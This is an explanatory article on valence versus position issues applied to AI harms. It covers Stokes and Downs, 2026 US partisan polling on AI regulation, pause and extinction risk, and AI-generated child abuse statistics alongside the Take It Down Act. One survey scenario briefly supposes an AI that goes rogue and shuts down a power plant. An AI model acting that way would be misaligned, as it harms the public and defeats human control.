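# Valence issues and position issues among AI harms: where the parties agree, where they divide, and whether agreement lasts

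## What is the difference between a valence issue and a position issue?

In political science, a valence issue is one on which nearly all voters want the same outcome, so parties compete over who can deliver it. On a position issue, voters want different outcomes, and parties compete by taking different stands. Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) include both kinds. Nobody campaigns for AI-generated images of child abuse, but people campaign both for and against requiring companies to get a government licence before releasing a powerful AI model. A candidate can therefore set herself apart by backing licensing, though some voters will like her less for it, but not by condemning the images.

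Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse of a child. Generated CSAM is made by an AI model, with or without a real child's likeness. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and people who argue about licences mostly have these models in mind.

Donald Stokes, an American political scientist then at the University of Michigan, drew the distinction between valence issues and position issues in 1963, in an attack on the leading theory of how parties win votes. His terms are hard to use well without some knowledge of that theory.

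### The theory Stokes attacked

The spatial model of voting began in 1929, when the economist Harold Hotelling asked where two competing sellers would set up shop. Suppose customers live evenly along a street that runs from 0 to 1, and each buys from the nearer shop. With shops at 0.25 and 0.75, the trade divides at 0.5 and each seller gets half. If the first shop moves to 0.65, the dividing point moves to 0.7 and that shop serves 70% of the street. The rival has the same incentive to move inward, and the shops stop moving only when they are side by side in the middle.

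In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs adapted a model of shops competing for customers along a street to parties competing for voters. He replaced the street with a scale of how far the government should intervene in the economy. Each voter has an ideal point on the scale, which is the policy he or she likes best, and votes for the party closest to it. Two parties that care only about winning will then both move to the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. A party that stands anywhere else would lose the median voter, and everyone on the far side, to an opponent at the median.

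Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023) point out in *Party strategies* that this result depends on many assumptions. Everyone has to vote, voters have to know where the parties stand, and the parties have to want office more than any particular policy. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, the parties move apart. With a third party in the race, there is no stable set of positions, because a party with a rival close on each side gains by moving to the other side of one of them. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two Party Convergence*, reverses the usual reading of Downs, arguing that two parties feel pressure to converge but that we should generally expect them not to.

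All of these revisions still place parties and voters along a single line. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, doubted that such a line existed. He thought that most spatial accounts fitted very poorly with the evidence on how large electorates and their leaders behave. Part of that evidence came from *The American Voter* (1960), a survey-based book he had written with three colleagues, which found that most Americans had little grasp of abstract ideology. A single left-right scale could not describe what such people were choosing between. He noted that Norway's agrarian party called itself the "Center" party, although its main support had nothing to do with being halfway between left and right. With that name, the party invited voters to forget about the scale and rally to its special cause.

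He also criticized the model for holding the space fixed, when in real politics the questions that matter change from one election to the next. Political scientists call an issue's importance to voters, relative to other issues, its salience. His other criticism was that the model places voters and party leaders in the same space, as if both groups saw the same contest.

The objection that lasted is that some issues have no scale on which to place the parties. A voter can be nearer to one party than to another only if there is an ordered set of alternatives and the parties stand at different places along it. Stokes called issues with such a set position issues, and defined them by the "advocacy of government actions from a set of alternatives" over which voters' preferences vary. On other issues, which he called valence issues, voters associate a party with a state of affairs that nearly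 all of them welcome or nearly all of them dislike. "Valence" is psychologists' word for the attraction or repulsion a thing has for a person.

Stokes took his examples from American elections. The main issues in 1952 were the Korean War, communism and corruption. No party favored corruption, so voters could not choose between positions on it. They could judge only which party they associated with corruption and which with cleaning it up. The economic panics of the nineteenth century worked the same way, because no party had been in favor of one. Stokes observed that parties argue over credit and blame when the condition is in the past, and over which of them is more likely to bring it about when it is in the present or future.

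The earlier book *Voting* (1954) separated issues of material interest from issues of "style", and put prohibition and civil liberties among the latter. Stokes remarked in a footnote that under his own definitions many of the style issues, including prohibition, would be position issues. People felt strongly about alcohol, on moral grounds, but they wanted opposite things. An AI harm can likewise be morally grave without being a valence issue.

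For Stokes, only evidence about voters and parties at a given time could show whether a problem poses a valence issue or a position issue; the problem's subject does not settle it. A valence issue becomes a position issue if a party with a real following adopts the opposite goal. The reverse happens if opponents of a goal stop opposing it and start claiming that they would reach it sooner.

### Valence as a number

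Later theorists found that they did not have to choose between Downs and Stokes. They could keep the scale and add a term. In the common version, a voter's utility from a party is

*u* = *v* − (*x* − *p*)²

where *x* is the voter's ideal point, *p* is the party's position and *v* is the party's valence. The squared term is a penalty for distance. Valence is a bonus that every voter grants the party, whatever that voter thinks about policy.

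Suppose a voter stands at 0.3, party A at 0 and party B at 0.5. A has a valence of 0.2 and B has a valence of 0. The voter gets 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.11 from A and 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 from B, so she votes for A, although B is closer to what she wants. Without its valence advantage, A would have scored −0.09 and she would have voted for B.

On positions alone, voters would divide halfway between the parties, at 0.25. A's bonus moves the dividing point to 0.45, so everyone between those two points votes for A even though B is closer. If B copies A's position, it does even worse, because the distance penalties are then equal and every voter prefers A. The weaker party therefore has a reason to stay away from the stronger party's position, while the stronger party can stay near the middle. Ansolabehere and Snyder (2000), in *Valence Politics and Equilibrium in Spatial Election Models*, studied elections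 with several policy dimensions, where purely spatial models almost never have a stable outcome. They showed that adding valence can produce one, and that the party with the advantage will generally take a moderate position.

British politics between 2005 and 2009 gives an idea of what a change in *v* looks like. In June 2007 Gordon Brown replaced Tony Blair as prime minister. Sanders, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *Downs, Stokes and the Dynamics of Electoral Choice*, describe the two men's ideological stances as virtually identical, so Labour's *p* hardly moved. Its poll ratings did. They rose over the summer on Brown's reputation for managing the economy, and fell sharply after the mortgage lender Northern Rock failed in September. (It was not a clean experiment. The Conservatives under David Cameron were moving towards the centre in these years as well as attacking Labour's competence.)

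Sanders and colleagues surveyed the same voters six times to see what made them change party. Voters' judgements about leaders and about which party could handle the main problems, along with a changeable sense of party attachment, had a larger direct effect than distance on policy. Distance also had an indirect effect, because people rated a party as more capable when it stood closer to them. The formula treats *v* and (*x* − *p*)² as separate quantities, but in real voters they are evidently related.

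### Two senses of the word

Political scientists use "valence" in two senses. In Stokes's examples it is a property of an issue, such as corruption, which everyone is against, while in the formula it is a property of a party, A, to which everyone gives an extra 0.2. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together. On a valence issue, the parties share the same goal, so voters choose between them mostly on competence. *Hunting a Snark* (Clarke, Whiteley and colleagues, 2013) says the argument on such issues is over "who can do the job", because "what the job should be" is already agreed.

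A party's reputation on an issue is also distinct from whether voters agree about that issue. A party may have a good reputation for carrying out a policy that half the country detests, and voters may all agree on a goal but trust neither party to reach it. Polls on which party would do a better job on AI measure reputation, not whether people agree about what should happen. Magyar and colleagues describe how the party sense of "valence" has since widened to include incumbency, campaign money and a likeable leader, so that it covers almost any electoral advantage other than a policy. It seems best to keep "valence" for issues and use "competence" for a party's reputation.

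Researchers still dispute whether competence ratings measure much at all. The political scientists Geoffrey Evans and Kat Chzhen argued that people's judgements of performance largely follow from the party they already support. In reply, Clarke and colleagues pointed to British panel surveys going back to 1963, in which between 29% and 43% of respondents changed or dropped their party attachment at some point across the waves. This is good evidence against the idea that party loyalty is fixed, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that loyalty colours judgement while it lasts. Clarke and colleagues accept that loyalty and judgement influence each other.

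The link between the two senses is clearest in Green's (2007) argument about Britain in *When Voters and Parties Agree*. She argued that competition there had come to turn on competence because the main parties and the electorate had converged on left–right questions. In the formula, when positions are close together, the distance penalties nearly cancel and the choice depends mostly on *v*. She found a different pattern on Europe. The same parties and voters, in the same years, could be close together on one set of questions and not on another, which is a reason to sort issues one at a time instead of labelling a whole subject as broad as "AI" or "the economy".

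Issue ownership is the public's decades-long belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. According to Egan's *Partisan Priorities*, which draws on thousands of survey questions from about forty years, Republicans own taxes and Democrats own health care in the United States. The public broadly agrees about the goal on both issues. Gallup asked Americans about their federal income tax 65 times between 1947 and 2010, and in all but a handful of those polls a majority said it was too high. In each of 27 national surveys from 1973 to 2010, a majority also said the country spent too little on health.

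Egan attributes a party's ownership of an issue to the priority the party gives it in lawmaking and spending. He did not find that the owning party had more popular policies on the issue, or that conditions improved when it governed. He also found that lawmakers respond less to public opinion on the issues their party owns, because activists are especially rigid on those issues. He distinguishes these "consensus issues" from "divisive issues" such as abortion and guns, where no party can gain with everyone because the public has no shared goal for a party to be associated with.

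Voters also have to find out where the parties stand, and most will not read a bill. An elite cue is a party leader's signal to supporters about which side of an issue is theirs. Such cues save voters the most effort on new and technical subjects. They can also give an issue two sides that it did not have before.

### Ends and means

An obvious objection to this distinction is that almost any issue looks like a valence issue if someone states its goal vaguely enough. Everybody wants safe AI, just as everybody wants a strong economy, but almost any such issue starts to look like a position issue once someone asks for details. If an issue's class depends on how a pollster words the question, the distinction may reflect the pollster's choices and not a political difference between issues.

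An issue's end and its means should be classified separately. The end is the outcome people want, and the means are the laws or policies proposed to reach it. Magyar and colleagues treat the economy as the textbook case. All voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, so the end is a valence issue. Some want to get there by raising taxes and social benefits and others by cutting both, so the means are a position issue. Anyone classifying AI harms therefore has to specify whether they are classifying the ends or the means.

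Generated CSAM shows how agreement on an end can exist alongside disagreement about the means. Suppose that everyone wants less of it. One possible means is to require websites to take images down, as the Take It Down Act does. That act is a 2025 federal law on intimate images published without consent. Another is to restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models and the developers cannot recall them. A person who hates the images as much as anyone may still oppose such a restriction, because she uses the models for research or does not want a few companies to control them. She disagrees only about the means, so it would be a mistake to count her as disagreeing about the end.

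People can even agree on a rule but disagree about who should make it. In the United States, much of that argument concerns preemption, which is when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Disputes over means affect whether agreement leads to durable governance, meaning rules that a legislature enacts, that survive the courts and a change of government, and that officials enforce. Such disputes can stop a law at any of those stages, even when nobody disputes its purpose.

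Separating ends from means does not fully answer the objection, because an end must also be specific enough that people could tell whether they had reached it. "Fewer generated images of child abuse in circulation" is specific enough, but "safe AI" is not. Two voters who both support "safe AI" may agree only on the phrase, since one may be thinking of algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of their race, sex or some similar trait, and the other of a frontier model that its makers cannot control.

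The other difficulty is that widely shared goals can conflict. Egan admits that Americans want both low taxes and more spending on health, and that no government can pursue every such goal at once. People usually agree on a goal other things being equal, but in politics goals compete. Two people may both want fewer AI harms and disagree about how much innovation or privacy they would give up for it. Their dispute is about how to rank goals, and it behaves like a position issue even though both want each goal taken alone.

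It also helps to treat the two classes as the ends of a range. *Beyond "position" and "valence"* (De Sio, 2010) places issues on a single continuum by overall agreement, so an issue with 95% of people on one side lies near the valence end and an issue with 55% lies near the position end. Overall agreement differs from the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer. If 97% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans support a ban, the country agrees despite a nine-point gap. If 51% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans support a rule, the gap is only two points, but the rule is still a position issue because both parties are split about evenly.

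## What do Republicans and Democrats say when polls ask about AI?

In American polls from the second half of 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the government should regulate AI more than it does, though the Democratic majorities were larger. The two groups differed more over priorities. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

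Whether this amounts to consensus depends on the question. People respond very differently to a question about keeping AI under human control than to one about pausing its development, even if the same person wrote both questions.

### Classifying a harm from survey data

Three questions do most of the work:

1. Do majorities of both parties want the same end?
2. Do majorities of both parties back the same measure for reaching it?
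3. Does their agreement survive when the pollster names a cost?

A harm is a valence issue among voters in both goal and measure if Republicans and Democrats want to prevent it, favor the same measure, and still favor that measure when pollsters mention a drawback. If they share the goal but not the measure, only the goal is a valence issue. If support for the measure collapses once pollsters mention a drawback, people agreed only while the measure seemed to have none. Measures seldom seem free of drawbacks for long, because the people they would burden have a reason to point the drawbacks out.

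A poll question that mentions a measure's drawback should use one that opponents raise. Most people will accept some inconvenience to technology companies, so a question about that is too easy. A question about falling behind China is a harder test, and President Trump uses that argument.

Majority support in each party is a low bar, but it separates a difference in degree from a split in direction. Parties differ in degree when most people in both want the same thing but the majority is larger in one, and they split in direction when most of one party wants the opposite of what most of the other wants. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans back a rule and everyone else opposes it. The partisan gap is 20 points, but a Republican candidate who attacks the rule displeases more of her own voters than she pleases. If the figures are 58% and 42%, the gap is only 16 points, but she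 gains by attacking the rule because most Republicans oppose it. Someone who looked only at the size of the gap would wrongly conclude that the parties are more divided in the first case.

### Which harms worry both parties?

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Both parties had majorities for this answer, but the Democratic one was 22 points larger. The Republican majority is thin given the margin of error, which was 2.9 points for the whole sample and is wider for one party's supporters. Only 8% of all adults thought AI was developing too slowly, so most of the remaining Republicans almost certainly thought the pace was about right.

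The same poll also asked how important various goals should be to the government, which is better evidence of the ends people want than their complaints about pace. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave those answers. The parties also gave similar answers on promoting innovation, which only about half of adults rated so highly. Republicans were more likely to stress growing the economy and competing with countries like China, and Democrats to stress limiting environmental harm. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important.

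Pollsters can compare harms fairly only if they ask about each one in the same words. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, comes close. The center asked adults what effect they expected AI to have on thirteen areas of life over the next ten years. It asked 1,320 people about six areas in June and July, and 1,330 people, mostly the same ones, about the other seven in February and March. The table shows nine of the thirteen areas, ordered by partisan gap.

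| Area | Democrats expecting a negative effect | Republicans expecting a negative effect | Partisan gap (points) | Republicans expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (Feb.–Mar.) | 52% | 46% | 6 | 17% |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 | 7% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | 14% |
| Government services (Feb.–Mar.) | 37% | 26% | 11 | 31% |
| Accuracy of news online | 57% | 45% | 12 | 15% |
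| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 | 31% |
| Household utility costs (Feb.–Mar.) | 45% | 31% | 14 | 15% |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 | 16% |
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | 17% |

Clear majorities of both parties expect harm from AI in only two areas, privacy and children's safety. Jobs come close, with exactly half of Republicans expecting harm. The gap between the parties is widest on the environment, but even there more than twice as many Republicans expect harm as expect a benefit. The parties lean opposite ways on only one of the thirteen areas, government services, and the Republicans' five-point lean towards expecting a benefit there could be due to chance.

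Sampling error on each partisan gap in the table is roughly seven points either way, so a gap of 9 is not reliably different from a gap of 12, though it probably is different from one of 21. A Fox News poll of registered voters in April found a similar order of worries. In that poll, 63% thought AI hurt privacy, 56% that it hurt job creation and 42% that it hurt the national economy (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

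These are also expectations, and expecting harm is different from wanting to prevent it. A Republican who expects AI to have little effect on the environment may care about it as much as a Democrat who expects severe damage. The distinction hardly matters for children's safety, because almost nobody is indifferent to it. It matters more for the environment, since Democrats also give protecting it a higher priority in the AP-NORC figures.

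Annenberg's list leaves out sexual deepfakes, fraud, algorithmic discrimination, bioweapons and loss of control. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked about harms closer to some of these. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read five scenarios and said whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties. Nationally, 70% said yes if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was lower for a major error in a legal case (58%) and incorrect study help (43%).

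Scores for the three gravest scenarios differ by only one point, although one resembles cases already in the news and another has never happened. Voters seem to have judged how serious the outcome was and paid little attention to how unusual it was. In most scenarios, scores in the six states, five of them Republican strongholds, were above the national average. This suggests that Republicans share the view, but the evidence is indirect because the state averages also include many Democrats.

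### Do both parties back the same measures?

Three polls asked about AI regulation in general, and in each one majorities of both parties favored more of it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October, 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Only 12% of all respondents wanted less. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) covers a University of Southern California poll of 2,980 people from the same month. In that poll, 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 72% of independents and others thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Annenberg asked a similar question in the summer, and the figures were 80% for Democrats and 58% for Republicans.

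The gaps between the parties are 13, 18 and 22 points. Part of the variation is sampling error, and part may come from the wording. Navigator asked whether people wanted more regulation, while the two universities asked whether the government had done too little. People can also use the second question to judge the government, and Democrats are more willing to criticize it with a Republican in the White House. If the wording did affect the answers, the narrowest gap better measures the parties' disagreement about regulation itself.

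Independents in Navigator's polling were less keen on regulation than either party, so support does not simply decline from left to right. Party is also a fairly weak dividing line in how people feel about AI. Navigator found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans felt more anxious than hopeful, a gap of 12 points. The gap between frequent users of AI (26%) and people who seldom or never use it (58%) was 32 points.

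Support for "more regulation" is a poor measure of which policies people want, though. A person who wants labels on generated videos and a person who wants government inspectors inside AI companies can both say yes to it. According to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), only 13% of Trump voters in a May Politico poll wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles for companies. That second figure combines two different policies, and a company facing strict regulations would much prefer broad principles.

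Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations and thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. A national majority does not show whether the parties agree, because it could consist of two-thirds of each party or of nearly all Democrats and a third of Republicans.

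*Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a July survey of voters in political battlegrounds found strong support from both parties for a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, and for a government-designed test of whether models are safe. Agreement matters most on specific proposals like these. When Navigator asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI and let them pick up to three bodies from a list, a third chose a new federal agency and nearly half chose independent experts outside government and industry. The two results are compatible, since a voter can favor an agency and still trust experts more. But support for a proposal on its own is weak evidence of how it would do against a rival.

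People were less sure which level of government should act. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. In each party, 15% chose the states, but 57% of Democrats chose the federal government compared with 47% of Republicans, who were more often unsure. Yet Toscano and Stone report that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and homes. Supporters and opponents of preemption could each cite one of these polls, but the results can both be right, because people may want the federal government to lead without wanting it to stop states from regulating. Answers also overlapped in a May Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026), in which 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulation, 51%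 the federal government, and 39% the states.

The Institute for Family Studies also tested whether a candidate's stance on AI would affect votes. Toscano and Stone described one candidate to each respondent, randomly assigning the candidate's party and stance. The candidate supported either making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centers. Respondents said whether the stance would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

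Trump voters and Harris voters both responded more favorably to a candidate who supported liability. Republicans nationally were close to neutral on limiting state regulation, though Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked it. Because the stances were assigned at random, they caused the differences in what people reported. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that this doesn't show whether a stance would change an actual vote. Respondents heard about one issue and one candidate, with no opponent and no party leader telling them what to think.

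### What happens when the question names a cost?

In Politico's September poll, Public First asked the same 2,064 adults about the danger of AI and the trade-offs of reducing it. The poll ran online from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. That share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, and 60% among Trump voters.

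Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters think AI poses a real danger to humanity's survival. The parties could have disagreed about whether the danger is real, as they have over climate change, even though people in both want humanity to survive.

Respondents also chose between two views of AI development. Overall, 48% said that AI is already good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% said that development should continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters favored one by 44% to 40%, according to Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

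A clear majority of Harris voters backed the pause, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided. The 14-point partisan gap is smaller than the 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast, but the pause is more contested because majorities in both parties agreed about the pace of AI. The parties don't yet lean in opposite directions on the pause, since slightly more Trump voters supported it than opposed it. With their voters this evenly divided, Republican leaders have little reason to fear them whichever side they take.

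The cost seems to have discouraged some voters in both camps from backing a pause. Among Harris voters, support for a pause was 12 points lower than the share who saw at least a moderate risk, and among Trump voters it was 16 points lower. Most Trump voters did not back a pause, partly because they were less concerned than Harris voters to begin with.

Politico then asked about a different cost, that of other countries pulling ahead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes its finding that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Many people, and Trump's voters in particular, also made it a priority to keep the lead over other countries. This fits with a survey from June, in which the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United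 States to be the leader in AI. A majority of one party and a minority of the other is about as near to a split in direction as these polls get. (It is still a split over priorities. A Democrat who does not think leadership important is not hoping for China to win.)

Other polls that named a cost found much more agreement:

- In December 2025, Balara (2025) reports, eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities "across the board" chose caution.
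- In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question presented it as potentially giving up the American lead.
- In mid-September, in a poll of 1,007 likely voters titled *Trump and AI* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.
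- Later that month, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

Quinnipiac's majority is so large that it must include most Republicans. Even if all of the 14% who did not support the standards were Republicans, and Republicans made up only 30% of the sample, supporters would still account for 16 of those 30 points. Frontier safety therefore has support in both parties on the mildest reading of the trade-off question, which is whether they will give up some speed for safety standards.

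The difference from Politico's results probably comes from the policy proposed as much as from what respondents were asked to give up for it. A pause is a far stronger step than a safety standard, and people may refuse to give up for a pause what they would gladly give up for a standard. The wording of the trade-off matters too. "Careful" is a pleasant word, and "innovation" alone doesn't tell respondents what they would lose, whereas they can picture falling behind a rival. Swartz's result is the hardest to reconcile with Politico's because the question also mentioned the lead over China, though it set that lead against stricter rules and Politico set it against slowing down.

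### What these polls cannot show

When Quinnipiac asked how important it was for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, 91% said very or somewhat important. Such agreement is easy to get because guardrails by definition prevent accidents, so respondents have little reason to oppose them.

Two surveys by the Institute for Family Studies suggest how answers change with the scope of a question. In the earlier survey, Toscano and Stone report, Americans wanted to stop companies from making sexual chatbots for minors by a margin of nine to one. The later survey asked about AI friends or companions for children in general. In that survey, 63% were opposed, including some who would allow exceptions, and 30% thought companions were all right if they did not replace human friends. The later question also covered products that some parents find harmless. Toscano and Stone also note that people's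 attitudes often shift slightly during a survey, so the order of the questions matters.

Sponsors choose the questions, and several have political aims. Navigator is a progressive project, and the Institute for Family Studies publicly warned against preemption before polling on it. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19% were more excited than concerned. It also quoted a lobbyist who concluded that "we need AI legislation now". Voters who are concerned about AI's risks do not necessarily support legislation, let alone a particular law.

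Sponsorship does not appear to make much difference on the central question of whether people want more regulation. Navigator, a progressive pollster, put Republican support at 61%, between the two universities' figures of 58% and 68%. If Navigator had worded its question to manufacture bipartisan support, it would presumably have found more. Sponsorship has more influence over which questions get asked. A group interested in families asks about children and liability, but no particular group has an interest in asking Republicans and Democrats the same question about deepfakes, discrimination and bioweapons.

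People also answer questions they have not thought about much. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer and compared their answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation for AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, nearly the same as the 0.66 for how often people used AI, so these answers were not random. The correlation was lower, at 0.55, on whether to build new data centers nearby, and opposition rose by 12 points in about four months. Politico's fieldwork came just after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on American companies to cooperate in slowing down, and some respondents may have been reacting to that news.

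A more serious limit is that few people consider AI a top priority. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. In July, when Puck (2026), a news outlet, asked voters for only the two most important issues facing the country, 4% named AI.

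*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% were in both groups, because 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The other 4% who prioritized AI must have had another concern in mind, perhaps their jobs. A politician reading the poll would have found little pressure to act on extinction.

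Many voters had also not yet connected AI with their party. In *Trump and AI*, the share of Republicans with no view on Trump's overall job performance rounded to 0%. On his handling of AI policy, 42% were not sure, while 40% approved and 18% disapproved.

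## Why is generated child abuse material the clearest case of agreement?

Almost everyone already abhorred images of child abuse before AI could make them, so voters do not need a cue from a party leader to form an opinion on generated CSAM. The Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images of both children and adults, passed the Senate without objection in 2025 and passed the House by 409 votes to 2.

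### How much of it is there?

In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse images online, confirmed 6,310 that were AI-generated, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The comparison with 2025 makes the growth look steadier than it was. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 generated images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, of which 8,029 date from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, only 13 of them videos. In 2025 there were 3,443 videos, so the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third. IWF's analysts say that offenders seem to have moved to video as open-source video models became available. The count includes only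 what the analysts found, which depends on where they look and what the public reports to them, so it is not an estimate of how much exists.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from online companies and the public. The CyberTipline received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. But NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) explains that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing investigators could act on. In May 2026 the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026) gave state lawmakers the 1.5 million figure without mentioning Amazon.

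Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is a little over 400,000, still about six times the 2024 figure. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down this total, including more than 200,000 reports in which the center could not tell how anyone had used AI. Over 145,000 concerned people using AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt, and over 30,000 concerned people who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse images from it with a prompt. Only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed such material.

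Counts of victims are much smaller but easier to interpret. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimized with generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender already had access to the child. In Britain, children can ask the Report Remove service to block sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

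### Real children, invented children and adults

An offender can use AI to turn a photograph of a real child into a sexual image or to generate a sexual image of a child who does not exist. The North Dakota memo separates the two cases because American law treats them differently. Federal law bans sexually explicit images altered to show an identifiable child, and courts have consistently applied that ban to altered photographs.

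Wholly synthetic images are harder to ban. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against images that merely appeared to show a child, reasoning that nobody had abused a child to make them. Congress passed a narrower law the next year, and *United States v. Anderegg*, a prosecution over generated images, tests how far such laws can reach. But a model that generates synthetic images may have been trained on pictures of real victims. In 2025 NCMEC received over 12,000 reports of abuse images in the data that companies use to train AI models.

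A sexual deepfake of an adult puts a real person's likeness into a sexual image. Adult pornography is legal, so the wrong lies in making the image without that person's consent, whereas a sexual image of a child is wrong regardless of consent.

### The votes in Congress and the states

On February 13, 2025, Senator Lisa Murkowski asked for unanimous consent to pass the Take It Down Act, and no senator objected, according to the Congressional Record. Under this procedure a single objection stops a bill, but senators cast no individual votes. A senator with doubts may stay silent to avoid being the one who blocked a bill about abused children.

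The House vote on April 28 is better evidence because it recorded how each member voted. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* gives the count as 409 to 2. The bill's lead sponsors in the Senate were Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

Both opponents were Republicans, and neither defended the images. Thomas Massie of Kentucky objected to the means, calling the bill "a slippery slope, ripe for abuse, with unintended consequences", The Daily Dot's *Congress overwhelmingly passes bill criminalizing AI revenge videos* reports. Eric Burlison of Missouri objected mainly to the rule being federal, arguing that states already had such laws, so a federal one would be redundant and constitutionally problematic, according to Louzader's *Congressman Eric Burlison One of Two Reps to Vote Against*.

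The parties agreed on the bill but had not made it a priority. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, complained in the House debate that someone had removed it from Congress's 2024 year-end package at the last moment. The bill then gained the support of the president and the First Lady.

Most states have legislated too. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, counts 45 states whose child pornography laws cover material that AI has made or altered. Since only five states are missing, the list must include most of the states each party controls. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) reports a January count of only 28 by MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws. MultiState was counting bans on *creating* the material, which may explain much of the difference, since a state can ban possession or distribution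 without banning creation.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The North Dakota memo notes that even this order exempted state laws on child safety.

### How the Take It Down Act works

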